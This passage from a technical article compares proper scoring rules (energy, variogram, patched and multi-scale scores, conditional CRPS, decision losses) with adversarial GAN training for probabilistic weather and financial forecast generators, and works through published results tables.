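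### Do published tests confirm the weakness?

This concern dates back to *Discrimination ability of the Energy score* (Pinson and Tastu, 2013), which compared pairs of two-variable normal distributions. It concluded that the energy score detects errors in the mean well, errors in variance less well, and errors in correlation poorly. Even forecasting zero correlation for perfectly correlated outcomes raised the score by only 7%. The formula above gives 6%, although it assumes many dimensions.

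*Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) used more realistic distributions. Alexander, Coulon and colleagues fitted eight models to daily exchange rates, interest rates and commodity prices, eight series at a time. They then treated each model in turn as the truth and generated 5,000 outcomes per date from it. In their exchange-rate example, the worst wrong model's energy score was only 25% higher than the true model's. The gap was over 200% on the version they came to prefer of the variogram score, which compares differences between pairs of variables.

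Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, dispute that such percentages mean anything. Adding a constant to a score changes the percentages without changing any comparison between forecasts. The Diebold–Mariano test is a better measure because it compares the average difference between two forecasts' scores with that difference's random variation. Ziel and Berk repeated the two-variable experiment with 512 outcomes and 16,384 members per forecast. For a true correlation of −0.8 and a forecast of 0.3, the energy score rose by only 5%, against 25% for the variogram score. But when the true correlation was 0, the test gave a strong result (a statistic of about 4 or more) once the forecast correlation reached −0.5 or 0.4 under the energy score, −0.5 or 0.6 under the variogram score, and −0.4 or 0.4 under the Dawid–Sebastiani score. The Dawid–Sebastiani score is equivalent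 to the logarithmic score for normal distributions, so the energy score was nearly as sensitive as the best rule available.

In a third study, *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023) measured sensitivity in larger problems. They built 19 kinds of faulty forecast and adjusted the size of each fault until the logarithmic score detected it 80% of the time from 30 outcomes. They then measured how often other scores detected the same faults. The table shows some of the results, averaged over problems of different sizes and with the most favourable ensemble size. For the CRPS and the energy score, it shows the better of two ways of computing them. Chance alone would give a detection rate of 0.05.

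| Fault in the forecast | CRPS of each variable, averaged | Energy score | Variogram score | Dawid–Sebastiani score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean too high in every variable | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Spread too small in every variable | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| Correlation between all variables missing | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Correlation within separate pairs missing | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
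| One cluster of outcomes missing | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The last row matters for mode collapse because no score on the list reliably detected a missing cluster that the logarithmic score could detect. The energy and variogram scores would need hundreds or thousands of outcomes to match the logarithmic score at detecting missing correlations. This is a demanding comparison, because the logarithmic score is not available for a generator.

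Marcotte and colleagues also ran a test on solar power, with 9,864 variables, 30 outcomes and 100 members. They treated a fitted model as the truth and tested a forecast with all its correlations removed. The energy and variogram scores detected the fault every time, while the averaged CRPS did no better than chance. The result surprised them, and they suggest that the problem may have been easy. One possible reason is that clouds and daylight affect many plants and hours together, and under the formula for the relative loss, the energy score's sensitivity to such widespread correlation does not fade as variables are added. When the fault was a constant error of 0.05 in every variable, the energy score's detection rate was only 0.19, while the CRPS detected the fault every time.

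The size of the ensemble explains much of the disagreement. In the example of 2,048 points along a line, the forecast that ignores correlation scores on average 0.033 worse than the truth, on a score of about 64. If each forecast had unlimited members, this difference would vary from day to day by only about 0.011, and one or two days would be enough to distinguish the forecasts. With ten members per forecast, the random choice of members adds noise of about 1.5, and a reliable comparison takes some 12,000 independent days. With 1,000 members, it takes about 120. Ziel and Berk used thousands of members, which removed nearly all of this noise.

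Training uses few ensemble members at a time, but it draws new ones on every pass through the record, so their noise gradually averages out. If a generator is flexible enough to reproduce the true distribution, the score's weak response to correlation therefore mainly slows learning. A real generator has to trade some errors against others, so the small penalty for wrong correlations also affects which errors remain after training. If removing the speckle improves the score by 0.05% and correcting a slightly narrow spread improves it by 0.26%, a generator that can't do both will score better by correcting the spread.

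### Learning the kernel, and what that brings back

MMD-GAN, the adversarial version of moment matching mentioned earlier, passes both forecasts and outcomes through a network f before applying the kernel. Training adjusts f to make the MMD as large as possible, while the generator makes it as small as possible:

min over generators, max over f, of E k(f(X), f(X′)) − 2E k(f(X), f(Y)) + E k(f(Y), f(Y′)).

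The network can learn to emphasise whatever still distinguishes forecasts from outcomes, such as texture. This effectively makes it a critic, so it brings back the difficulties of adversarial training.

Forecasting adds another difficulty, because the last term needs two outcomes for the same past. Training with a fixed kernel can omit this term. In an MMD-GAN the term depends on f, and omitting it would reward f for magnifying the ordinary randomness of the weather, even when the generator is perfect. An MMD-GAN for forecasting therefore has to pool pairs of past and outcome from different days, as an ordinary critic does, and loses the advantage of scoring each day's ensemble separately.

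A transformation need not be learned against the generator, however. In the line example, leave the first value as it is and replace every other value yᵢ by

(yᵢ − 0.9yᵢ₋₁)/√0.19.

The new values are independent with variance 1 for real outcomes, but have variance (1 + 0.81)/0.19 ≈ 9.5 for forecasts that ignore correlation. The transformation turns an error in correlation into an error in spread, which raises the relative loss of the energy score from 0.05% to about 50%. Ten ensemble members on a single day are now enough to detect the error. Ziel and Berk's warning about percentages does not undermine this result, because the difference is now much larger than the noise.

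Nobody knows the ideal transformation for weather maps, and it would change from day to day. But there are rough substitutes, which all rely on the same fact. If T is any fixed transformation of a map, then applying a proper score to the transformed forecast and the transformed outcome gives another proper score, because T(X) and T(Y) have the same distribution whenever X and Y do. The new score is strictly proper if the original was and T is one-to-one, meaning that T gives different maps different results.

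### Why adding scores is safe

Most useful transformations discard something and so give scores that are proper but not strictly proper. Adding the energy score of the whole map repairs this. Let S₁ be strictly proper, S₂ proper, and a₁ and a₂ positive weights. If the truth is Q and the forecast is some other distribution P, then

S₁(P, Q) > S₁(Q, Q) and S₂(P, Q) ≥ S₂(Q, Q).

Multiplying by the weights and adding gives

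a₁S₁(P, Q) + a₂S₂(P, Q) > a₁S₁(Q, Q) + a₂S₂(Q, Q),

so the sum is strictly proper. The unbiased gradients carry over too, since the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients.

The proof holds for any positive weights, however small. If the energy score contributes a thousandth of the total, the sum is still strictly proper, but its slope in the directions that only the energy score covers is a thousandth of what it could be. The weights must also account for different units. An energy score of pressure heights is in metres, while some other scores are in metres squared, so weights that suit one variable can be useless for another.

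### Patches and differences between points

The patched score applies the energy score to small overlapping regions and adds up the results:

S(P, y) = Σ ES(P_b, y_b), summed over patches b,

where P_b and y_b are the forecast distribution and the outcome restricted to patch b. Pacchiardi and colleagues use square patches of 8 by 8 or 16 by 16 grid points. A small patch has fewer values to dilute the effect of local correlation. In the line example, a patch of 64 neighbouring points raises the relative loss from 0.05% to roughly 1.5%. The computation is cheap. If patches overlap by half in both directions, each grid point belongs to about four of them, and the distances take about four times as much arithmetic as before, still very little next to running the generator.

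The patched score is not strictly proper, because it ignores how distant regions vary together. A generator could produce perfect forecasts for Europe and for North America but combine them at random, and the score would not penalize this because no small patch covers both. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore add the energy score of the whole map. They took the idea of patches from adversarial image generation, where Phillip Isola and colleagues designed a critic that outputs a separate value for each patch of an image.

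The variogram score compares pairs of grid points directly. Michael Scheuerer and Thomas Hamill introduced it in 2015 for evaluating weather forecasts:

S(P, y) = Σ w_ij (|y_i − y_j|^p − E|X_i − X_j|^p)², summed over pairs i, j.

The weights w_ij are usually larger for nearby points, and Pacchiardi and colleagues make them inversely proportional to distance on the globe. In the line example with p = 1, the average difference between neighbours is 0.36 for real outcomes and 1.13 for independent forecasts, so the two are easy to tell apart. Alexander and colleagues found p = 0.5 most reliable. With p = 2, where large differences dominate, a wrong model sometimes got a better score than the right one, even after 5,000 outcomes.

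The score squares an expectation, so replacing that expectation with the average over m members biases the score. For each pair of points, it adds the variance of |X_i − X_j|^p divided by m. Training could then lower the score by making the members too much alike. The unbiased version estimates the squared expectation using products of values from two different members, as with the pair term of the kernel score.

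Memory use is a bigger obstacle because it grows with the square of the number of grid points. A map of 2,048 points has about 2.1 million distinct pairs. For a batch of 64 days with ten members each, storing all the pairwise differences takes over 5 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. A grid of a million points has 500 billion pairs per member. Restricting the sum to nearby points would solve this, but it would leave out pairs of distant points.

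The variogram score is also far from strictly proper. It depends on the forecast only through the average of |X_i − X_j|^p for each pair of points, so it cannot distinguish distributions that share those averages. For example, raising every forecast value by 50 metres or reversing the sign of every value leaves the score unchanged. Its insensitivity to shifts is why its detection rate for a shifted mean was only 0.10 in Marcotte and colleagues' tests. Its strengths complement those of the energy score and the CRPS, so adding one of these makes sense for practical reasons as well as for propriety.

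### Scales, spectra and pretrained features

Averages over areas expose missing correlation in another way. In the line example, the mean of 16 neighbouring values has a standard deviation of 0.78 for real outcomes and 0.25 for independent forecasts, because independent errors cancel. Such averages matter in practice, since a flood depends on the total rain over a river basin and not on the rain at one gauge. A multi-scale score averages the map over blocks of 2 by 2 points, then 4 by 4 and so on, and adds up the energy scores at all levels:

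S(P, y) = Σ a_l ES(T_l(P), T_l(y)), summed over levels l,

where T_l is the averaging at level l and T_l(P) the distribution of the averaged forecasts. Each level has a quarter as many values as the one before, so the whole sum takes only about a third more arithmetic than the energy score alone. If the original map counts as the first level, the sum is strictly proper.

A spectral score uses the Fourier transform to write a map as a sum of waves, from patterns that span the globe to ripples between neighbouring points. The transform, suitably scaled, preserves distances, so the energy score of all the coefficients together equals that of the map. The benefit comes from scoring each band of wavelengths separately, using the multi-scale formula with T_l keeping only the waves in band l. In the line example, the variance of real outcomes ranges from 19 for the longest waves to 1/19 for the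 shortest, while independent forecasts have a variance of 1 at every wavelength. The amplitude of their shortest waves is therefore more than four times too large, which is obvious once those waves are scored separately from the long ones. The fast Fourier transform needs about d log d operations, so the method suits large grids.

Scoring bands separately ignores the relation between them. A weather front is sharp because waves of many lengths line up at one place. Shifting each band by a different random amount would blur the front but leave the distribution within each band nearly unchanged. Some spectral losses compare only the sizes of the waves and ignore their positions, so they give the same score to a storm over Ireland and an identical one over Poland. These scores are proper but not strictly proper, so the energy score of the whole map is again needed to penalize the errors they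 miss.

T can also extract features with a frozen pretrained network, which may respond to fronts or cloud textures that no simple formula describes. The generator's loss is then the energy or kernel score of the features, and the gradient passes through the frozen network to the forecast. Running every member forwards and backwards through this network takes about as much compute as running a critic of the same size on the forecasts, but there are no critic updates and no gradient penalty.

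Strict propriety depends on whether the features identify the map completely. Networks trained for recognition usually discard detail, so two different maps can have the same features. A frozen network also cannot adapt when the generator learns to produce forecasts with realistic features but unrealistic details, whereas a critic would. The signature kernel from the last section also compares fixed features, in its case a list of integrals.

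### Conditional CRPS

Roordink and Hess, in *Scoring rule nets*, approach dependence through conditional distributions. For two variables, their conditional CRPS is

CRPS(P(X₁), y₁) + CRPS(P(X₂ | X₁ = y₁), y₂).

The first term scores the forecast for the first variable. The second scores the forecast for the second variable once the first is known, so it depends directly on their correlation. If both variables are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, a forecast that assumes independence scores 39% worse than the true distribution under this score, and about 4% worse under the energy score. In Roordink and Hess's comparison, the conditional CRPS rose more steeply with errors in correlation than the energy score or the logarithmic score did.

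For more variables, the score is the sum of the CRPS values for a chosen list of conditional distributions. This sum is always proper for forecasts with finite means. It is strictly proper if the distributions are discrete or have densities and the list includes a complete chain, in which each variable is conditioned on all those before it. Roordink and Hess show that no version is strictly proper for every distribution with a finite mean.

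The need for a density already excludes many generators. More basically, the conditional CRPS requires the forecast for X₂ given X₁ = y₁, which a generator cannot supply because no member, even among ten thousand, will have exactly the observed value at the first grid point. Roordink and Hess avoid this problem by having their network output the parameters of a mixture of normal distributions, for which the conditional distributions have formulas. Even then, conditioning on many variables requires inverting large matrices, which can make gradients unstable, so they condition on at most one variable at a time. The resulting score checks every pair of variables but is strictly proper only when there are two variables. Their mixture networks did best on 6 of 12 measures in synthetic tests with two to five variables. The conditional CRPS suits small problems where a parametric distribution is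 adequate, but it does not repair the training of an unrestricted generator.

### Adding the cost of decisions

All these repairs emphasise statistical features of the map. One can instead emphasise the errors that would cost a user most. Raeth and Ludwig (2026), in *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models*, published in July, add such a term to the energy score. Let c(a, y) be the cost of taking action a when the outcome is y, and let a*(P) be the action with the lowest expected cost under forecast P. The decision loss is the cost that actually follows from acting on the forecast:

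S_c(P, y) = c(a*(P), y).

It is a proper score, because no action has a lower expected cost than the best action under the true distribution. It is not strictly proper, because different forecasts can lead to the same action. Raeth and Ludwig train on

(1 − w) × energy score + w × decision loss,

with w below 1, so the sum lemma makes the total strictly proper.

One of their tasks concerns a wind farm that must commit to an output a between 0 and 1. Turbines shut down in very strong wind, and the farm then pays a penalty for failing to deliver. The cost is −a + λ max(0, a − power)². If the turbines shut down with probability p and otherwise run at full power, then with λ = 5 the expected cost is −a + 5pa², and the best commitment is 1/(10p), capped at 1. With p = 0.2 the farm should commit to half its capacity. For any p up to 0.1 it should commit fully, so forecasts of 2% and 8% have the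 same decision loss, and the gradient of that loss is zero in this range. Above 0.1 the gradient pushes the forecast towards the correct chance of a shutdown.

To compute this gradient, the program finds the best action for the current members by numerical optimisation, then calculates how that action would change if each member moved slightly. Members in regions where the outcome does not affect the choice of action contribute nothing to the gradient. The best action for ten members differs a little from the best action for the full forecast distribution, which biases the loss. Raeth and Ludwig prove that, under some conditions, this bias moves the best attainable forecast away from the truth by at most a constant times w/((1 − w)m), measured by energy-score divergence. In a synthetic test with ten members, choosing the action from the members instead of the full distribution raised costs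 by only 1% to 2%.

In that test the outcome fell into one of two clusters, and the rarer one led to large losses. A diffusion model trained on the energy score alone gave this high-loss cluster too little probability. Raising w corrected this, but at w = 1 the forecasts degenerated to extreme values, even though they still led to good decisions. This shows that the energy score is needed to keep the rest of the distribution accurate.

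Results on the real tasks were more modest. For wind speeds six hours ahead at a site off Norway, the diffusion model improved in the shutdown region, which made up about 5% of the data. With w = 0.9, the energy score there improved by 12%, the cost of decisions by 11%, and the match between predicted and actual costs by 22%. Forecasts at moderately strong winds became slightly worse, and the average cost over all days hardly changed. A generator that maps noise to a forecast in one pass, the type of model discussed here, was already well calibrated in the shutdown region. It improved consistently there only under the heaviest penalty, and its overall energy score worsened as w increased.

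The second real task was using day-ahead forecasts to protect crops in Berlin against frost. The one-pass generator's predicted costs matched actual costs up to about 15% better, but the costs stayed nearly flat. Raeth and Ludwig attribute this to frost occurring in a quarter of the data, so that the model had already learned enough about it from the energy score alone. With w above 0.5, some forecasts lost their spread around the freezing point.

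The method needs a separate model for each user's costs, a search for the right w, and an optimisation at every training step. The outcome in all three tasks was a single number, so they did not test whether a decision loss can train a generator to reproduce dependence between variables. In principle it can, when the cost depends on outcomes at several places at once. In the solar example of Marcotte and colleagues, an operator chooses which plants to shut for maintenance and how much power to sell. Forecasts without correlations reduced the operator's profit by 2.3%, even though the forecast for each variable on its own was perfect.

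## What happened when both methods were tried on the same forecasting tasks?

In the most direct comparison, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained the same generators on the same records, sometimes with a scoring rule and sometimes against a critic. They used two small chaotic systems and the pressure maps. The original GAN did badly on every task. WGAN-GP did better, but usually still worse than the generators trained with scoring rules, and the exceptions depend on the measure used.

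### The tasks and the search for settings

Both chaotic systems go back to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. Lorenz63 has three variables, which follow

dx/dt = σ(y − x),  dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y,  dz/dt = xy − βz.

Pacchiardi and colleagues solved these equations with σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 2.667. They recorded only y, every 0.3 time units, which gave 30,000 values. Their version of Lorenz96 has eight slow variables arranged in a ring, each coupled to 32 fast ones. They recorded only the slow variables, 20,000 times, at intervals roughly equivalent to one day of real weather in terms of predictability. They used the first 60% of each record for training, the next 20% for choosing settings and the last 20% for testing.

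The task was to forecast the next observation from the last ten. The generator processes these ten observations in order with a recurrent layer, appends noise to the resulting summary, and passes both through three ordinary layers. The critic has nearly the same structure but takes a forecast or a real outcome instead of noise. For the pressure maps, the generator is a U-Net, which compresses its input and then expands it, with direct connections between the two halves that carry fine detail across at each scale. The critic for the maps returns a separate value for each region. The test years were 2017 and 2018.

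Pacchiardi and colleagues tried six learning rates for each scoring rule, from 0.1 down to 0.000001, and chose between them by the loss on held-out data. They tried far more settings for the adversarial methods. On each Lorenz system, they tried 14 learning rates for the generator, 14 for the critic and two sizes of recurrent layer, which makes 392 runs for the original GAN. For WGAN-GP they also tried 1, 3, 5 and 10 critic updates per generator update, which makes 1,568 runs. On the pressure maps, they did 49 runs for each adversarial method.

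The best runs used very different learning rates for the generator and the critic, so a search that gave both networks the same rate would have missed these settings. On the maps, the chosen WGAN-GP run used 0.00001 for the generator and 0.01 for the critic. On Lorenz96, the two rates in the best-calibrated run differed by a factor of more than 3,000.

Pacchiardi and colleagues could not rank the runs by adversarial loss, so they selected up to three for each method: the one with the most accurate mean, the best-calibrated one, and a compromise between the two. For comparison, they also trained a network without noise to minimize squared error.

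### The Lorenz systems

| Training | Lorenz63: calibration error | Lorenz63: R² | Lorenz96: calibration error | Lorenz96: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | – | 0.998 | – | 0.991 |
| Energy score | 0.038 | 0.996 | 0.021 | 0.993 |
| Kernel score | 0.091 | 0.998 | 0.220 | 0.994 |
| Energy + kernel | 0.100 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 0.993 |
| GAN, most accurate | 0.483 | 0.973 | 0.464 | 0.970 |
| GAN, best calibrated | 0.086 | −1.117 | 0.267 | 0.454 |
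| GAN, compromise | 0.359 | 0.825 | 0.370 | 0.859 |
| WGAN-GP, most accurate | 0.471 | 0.943 | 0.413 | 0.974 |
| WGAN-GP, best calibrated | 0.027 | 0.444 | 0.057 | 0.717 |
| WGAN-GP, compromise | 0.210 | 0.700 | 0.165 | 0.850 |

Training with the energy score produced forecasts that were both accurate and well calibrated on each system, whereas no adversarial run achieved both. The accurate adversarial runs had calibration errors between 0.41 and 0.48, close to the 0.5 of a collapsed generator, and the well-calibrated ones had inaccurate mean forecasts.

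WGAN-GP has the lowest calibration error on Lorenz63, at 0.027, but that run's typical error is 12 times the error from training with the energy score. When the two measures disagree like this, a proper score such as the CRPS shows which forecasts are better overall. If forecasts are roughly calibrated and errors roughly normal, the CRPS is about 0.56 times the typical error. That is about 0.006 of the observed range for the energy score and 0.070 for this WGAN-GP run.

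On Lorenz96, the kernel score's mean forecast was the most accurate in the table, but its calibration error was 0.22, much worse than that of two of the three WGAN-GP runs. The bandwidth may be the cause, because a kernel that is too wide hardly responds to errors in spread. Pacchiardi and colleagues set the bandwidth by the median rule, which, judging from the R² values, made it about 17 times the typical forecast error on Lorenz96 and nearly 20 times on Lorenz63. On the pressure maps, where forecasts are much less certain, the ratio was only about 2, and the kernel score was slightly better calibrated than the energy score.

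Some results do not fit this explanation. Pacchiardi and colleagues repeated the Lorenz experiments with plain fully connected networks. On Lorenz96, the calibration error was 0.118 for the kernel score, 0.123 for the energy score and 0.156 for their sum. The best WGAN-GP run was nearly as well calibrated as the sum, with a calibration error of 0.168, although its typical error was more than six times as large. WGAN-GP's only win had been on Lorenz63, and it disappeared with the change of network. Its best calibration error there rose from 0.027 to 0.326, while the energy score's rose only from 0.038 to 0.051.

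Lorenz63 is also an odd test of uncertainty. The equations contain no randomness, and ten successive values of y should nearly determine the hidden x and z, so the true forecast distribution is very narrow. A generator needs spread mostly to account for its own errors. On Lorenz96, according to the paper's appendix, the recurrent generator receives a single random number although it forecasts eight variables. All its forecasts from the same past therefore lie along one curve in eight-dimensional space, whichever loss it is trained with, and none of the three measures would reveal this.

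### The pressure maps

For the maps, Pacchiardi and colleagues added the variogram score, which compares differences between pairs of grid points, and the patched energy score, which is computed on squares of 8 by 8 or 16 by 16 points.

| Training | Calibration error | NRMSE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | – | 0.116 | 0.530 |
| Squared error, 16-point patches | – | 0.114 | 0.551 |
| Energy score | 0.086 | 0.121 | 0.497 |
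| Kernel score | 0.080 | 0.120 | 0.510 |
| Energy + kernel | 0.079 | 0.119 | 0.515 |
| Energy + variogram | 0.090 | 0.119 | 0.518 |
| Kernel + variogram | 0.170 | 0.120 | 0.505 |
| Patched energy, 8 points | 0.055 | 0.119 | 0.522 |
| Patched energy, 16 points | 0.069 | 0.119 | 0.525 |
| GAN, most accurate | 0.484 | 0.157 | 0.142 |
| GAN, best calibrated | 0.313 | 0.249 | −2.797 |
| GAN, compromise | 0.362 | 0.169 | −0.012 |
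| WGAN-GP | 0.101 | 0.130 | 0.434 |

Of the 49 WGAN-GP runs, one was both the most accurate and the best calibrated, so the table has only one row for WGAN-GP. That run forecasts reasonably well, but the patched energy score with small patches has roughly half its calibration error and a 9% lower typical error. The plain energy score also improves on it, but by less.

The original GAN failed in two ways. In the most accurate run and the compromise run, the members for a given day differed from one another far less than the real map differed from their mean, so the generator had largely stopped using its noise. A critic cannot easily detect this when the data contain only one outcome for each past. The best-calibrated run produced more varied members, but its maps contained features that do not occur in the real atmosphere. Its R² of −2.8 is an average over grid points with a standard deviation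 of 17, so a minority of very bad points must account for much of the low score.

WGAN-GP beat only one score on calibration, kernel plus variogram, with a calibration error of 0.101 against 0.170, and it did not beat that score on accuracy. The variogram formula may be part of the cause. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe it as unbiased, but it squares an average over the ten ensemble members and so favours members that are too similar. This bias can't be the full explanation, because energy plus variogram uses the same formula and had a calibration error of 0.090. The variogram runs also used batches of 48 days instead of 128, because the larger batch did not fit in memory.

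The patched score performed well without any tuning of its weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues wanted the patches and the whole map to contribute similar amounts, and they estimated that the patches together would weigh four times as much. Their estimate assumes that the energy score grows in proportion to the number of grid points. With power 1 it grows with the square root of that number, so the patches weighed about 11 times as much as the whole map for 16-point patches and about 23 times as much for 8-point patches. The whole-map term, the only part that makes the sum strictly proper, supplied between 4% and 8% of the loss. The version with 8-point patches relied on this term least and was better calibrated, although calibration at single grid points would not show any harm from a weak whole-map term.

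### How many members does training need?

Pacchiardi and colleagues repeated the energy-score run on the maps with different numbers of members per day, keeping the learning rate that had worked best with ten members.

| Members | Calibration error | NRMSE | R² | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.121 | 0.494 | 13.7 |
| 3 | 0.070 | 0.118 | 0.534 | 19.1 |
| 5 | 0.073 | 0.116 | 0.545 | 29.6 |
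| 10 | 0.086 | 0.121 | 0.497 | 54.2 |
| 20 | 0.074 | 0.118 | 0.533 | 107.0 |
| 30 | 0.074 | 0.117 | 0.541 | 159.2 |
| 50 | 0.075 | 0.117 | 0.538 | 258.7 |

An ensemble of ten members, the default in all the main experiments, gave the worst calibration of the seven sizes tested and nearly the worst accuracy. There is no reason for ten to be worse than both five and twenty, so this is probably luck. Two members gave the best calibration and the lowest R², which may be luck as well. The table does show that a couple of members are enough, as expected from the unbiased gradient. With five members, the mean forecast was as accurate as that of the network trained on squared error, so learning a whole distribution did not reduce accuracy.

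The table also gives a rough idea of how much results vary between runs. The paper does not otherwise report this, since its standard deviations describe variation between grid points. Calibration error varies by up to 0.024 between runs, and R² by up to 0.05. The calibration gap between the energy score and WGAN-GP in the main comparison is smaller than that, at 0.015. Still, all seven energy-score runs beat the WGAN-GP run, which was the best of 49, on calibration, accuracy and R².

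From 2 to 50 members, each extra member adds about 5.1 seconds to an epoch. This steady increase confirms that practically all the time goes to running the generator and almost none to computing the distances between members. Patches add about 5% to the time.

### What the two methods cost

On the same graphics processor, an epoch took 7.0 seconds with WGAN-GP, about twice as long with the energy score using two members, and about eight times as long using ten. The energy score's advantage was that its loss on held-out data showed when to stop training, which was at epoch 100, while the adversarial runs continued to epoch 1,000. It also had one learning rate to choose instead of two.

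| Training | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Runs | Whole search, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 7.0 | 1,000 | 49 | 343,000 |
| Energy score, 10 members | 54.2 | 100 | 6 | 32,500 |
| Energy score, 2 members | 13.7 | 100 | 6 | 8,200 |
| Patched energy, 8 points, 10 members | 56.7 | 400 | 6 | 136,000 |
| Energy score, 10 members, no early stopping | 54.2 | 1,000 | 6 | 325,200 |
| Energy score, 2 members, no early stopping | 13.7 | 1,000 | 6 | 82,200 |

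The search took about 95 hours for WGAN-GP and 9 for the energy score with ten members. Early stopping cuts the energy score's search time by a factor of 10 and its smaller grid cuts it by a factor of 8, but each of its epochs takes nearly 8 times as long. Without early stopping, the two searches would take almost the same time. With two members, the energy score's search is faster with or without early stopping.

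These totals assume that all six runs stop at the same epoch as the best one, but some would surely have taken longer. Training with the patched score took four times as long as with the plain energy score, probably because its best learning rate was ten times smaller. A single run with the patched score took 22,700 seconds, compared with 7,000 for WGAN-GP, so the best-calibrated model in the study was one of the slower ones to train once the settings were known.

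Pacchiardi and colleagues make the stronger claim that even energy plus variogram, the slowest of their losses, takes less time than WGAN-GP. This holds with early stopping, which cuts the variogram search to about 146,000 seconds, compared with 343,000 for WGAN-GP. Without early stopping, the search's six runs would take 584,280 seconds. The paper describes WGAN-GP's time as only slightly smaller than this, but it is 41% smaller.

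An epoch is also an imperfect unit for comparing the two methods, because they may update the generator a different number of times in each one. An epoch is one pass through the record, or 80 batches of 128 days. Energy score training updates the generator on every batch, which takes 0.68 seconds with ten members. WGAN-GP takes 0.09 seconds per batch, but in its standard form it updates the generator only once for every five updates of the critic. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not state whether they kept that ratio on the maps. If they did, one generator update took nearly half a second, and most of the apparent difference in speed disappears.

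### Weak points of the comparison

In their abstract, Pacchiardi and colleagues say they outperform "state-of-the-art adversarial approaches", but the approaches they tested date from 2014 and 2017. It was known by 2018 that WGAN-GP can fail to converge in cases where the original GAN with a simple gradient penalty succeeds, and the comparison does not include that version. They are more careful in the main text, where they concede that specialised adversarial training would probably do better and count it as an advantage that the scoring rules worked off the shelf.

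With 1,568 runs against 6, WGAN-GP had ample opportunity to find a good setting on the Lorenz systems, so its failure to combine accuracy with calibration is stronger evidence against it than a failure after six runs would have been. The unequal search also exaggerates how much compute adversarial training needs. Some extra searching is unavoidable, since trying six learning rates for each of two networks makes 36 pairs, but nobody needs 1,568 runs, and Pacchiardi and colleagues say that such a search is feasible only on toy systems.

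A bigger problem is that the two methods' runs were selected by different rules. Settings for the score-trained models were chosen by their own loss, while adversarial runs were included in the table because they were extreme on one of the measures it reports. The 0.027 on Lorenz63 is the best calibration among 1,568 adversarial attempts, and no one looked for the best-calibrated score-trained run. Both methods could have been selected by CRPS or energy score on the held-out years, since a generator trained against a critic also produces ensembles. The same score could have been used to decide when to stop each adversarial run, and WGAN-GP might then also have gained much of the factor of 10 from early stopping. Selecting by the energy score would have favoured the models trained on it, but this bias would have been smaller than the one that the lack of a stopping rule introduced into the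 compute comparison.

The results tables also contain no proper score on the test data. They report calibration and accuracy separately, so a vague but calibrated forecaster can rank first on calibration. All three measures ignore joint structure, which matters more than usual here because one would expect a critic to do well on texture and the energy score to do poorly. The only evidence on this is a set of maps for one test date. In these maps, the ensemble members' deviations from their mean look roughly like the real map's deviation for both the patched energy score and WGAN-GP.

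### Simulated price paths

Issa, Horvath and colleagues (2023), in *Non-adversarial training of Neural SDEs with signature kernel scores*, ran a similar contest in finance. Their generator is a neural stochastic differential equation, or neural SDE, which builds a path in small steps:

dY = μ(t, Y) dt + σ(t, Y) dW.

One network, μ, gives the average change at each step, and another, σ, scales the random change dW. Patrick Kidger and colleagues had trained such models, called SDE-GANs, against a Wasserstein critic that takes the whole path as input. Issa and colleagues replaced the critic with the signature kernel score, which compares whole paths and depends on the order of events. They also tried a version that needs less computation because it keeps only the first few terms of the signature.

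The comparison used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples. The test was applied to batches of generated and real paths at five points in time, and a generator failed when the test rejected the hypothesis of equal distributions at the 5% level. A perfect generator would fail about 5% of the time. On simulated paths from the rough Bergomi model, a standard but difficult model of share prices, SDE-GAN failed 68% to 87% of the tests, while the model trained with the signature kernel score failed 5% to 7%. On geometric Brownian motion, a simpler model of share prices, SDE-GAN failed 5% to 41% of the tests, depending on the time point, and the model trained with the signature kernel score failed 5% to 6%.

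In *Efficient Training of Neural Stochastic Differential Equations by Matching Finite Dimensional Distributions*, Zhang, Viktorov and colleagues (2024) later repeated the experiment on exchange rates with five random seeds and added their own method. The table gives the range of rejection rates over the five time points for paths of 64 steps.

| Training | Issa: EUR/USD | Issa: USD/JPY | Zhang: EUR/USD | Zhang: USD/JPY |
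|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDE-GAN | 63–100% | 21–70% | 89–100% | 73–93% |
| Signature kernel score | 4–13% | 3–9% | 39–70% | 29–38% |
| Truncated signature score | 4–38% | 44–98% | 98–100% | 88–100% |
| Two-time kernel score | – | – | 5–13% | 6–10% |

The signature kernel score beat the critic in both studies, but its near-perfect result in the first was not reproduced in the second, by Zhang and colleagues. There, its rejection rates had a standard deviation of around 40 percentage points between seeds, so some runs must have been nearly perfect and others nearly useless. Training in that study was therefore unreliable even without a critic. SDE-GAN, which uses a critic, also did worse in the second study, perhaps because it trained for 5,000 steps instead of 10,000.

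Issa and colleagues found SDE-GAN clearly harder to use than the signature score. SDE-GAN's loss tended to oscillate even after they had tuned both networks, and a converged model was very difficult to obtain on their hardware. The signature score fails if the paths are scaled too large or too small, a weakness that Dodson and Dutta later encountered on weather maps. SDE-GAN's critic was less sensitive to scale.

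The two-time kernel score of Zhang and colleagues avoids signatures. It draws two random times t₁ and t₂, and applies an ordinary Gaussian kernel score to the pair of values at those times:

S(P, y) = average over t₁, t₂ of S_k(P at (t₁, t₂), (y(t₁), y(t₂))).

For a continuous Markov process this is strictly proper. The joint distributions at all pairs of times determine where the process starts and how it moves from any one time to any later one, and nothing else is left to know. The computation grows in proportion to the number of time steps, whereas the signature kernel requires solving an equation on a grid of step pairs and so grows with the square. Training times in hours, on one modern graphics processor, show the difference:

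| Training | 64 steps | 256 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDE-GAN | 0.64 | 4.21 | over 80 |
| Signature kernel score | 0.66 | 7.80 | failed to run |
| Truncated signature score | 0.31 | 1.34 | 5.61 |
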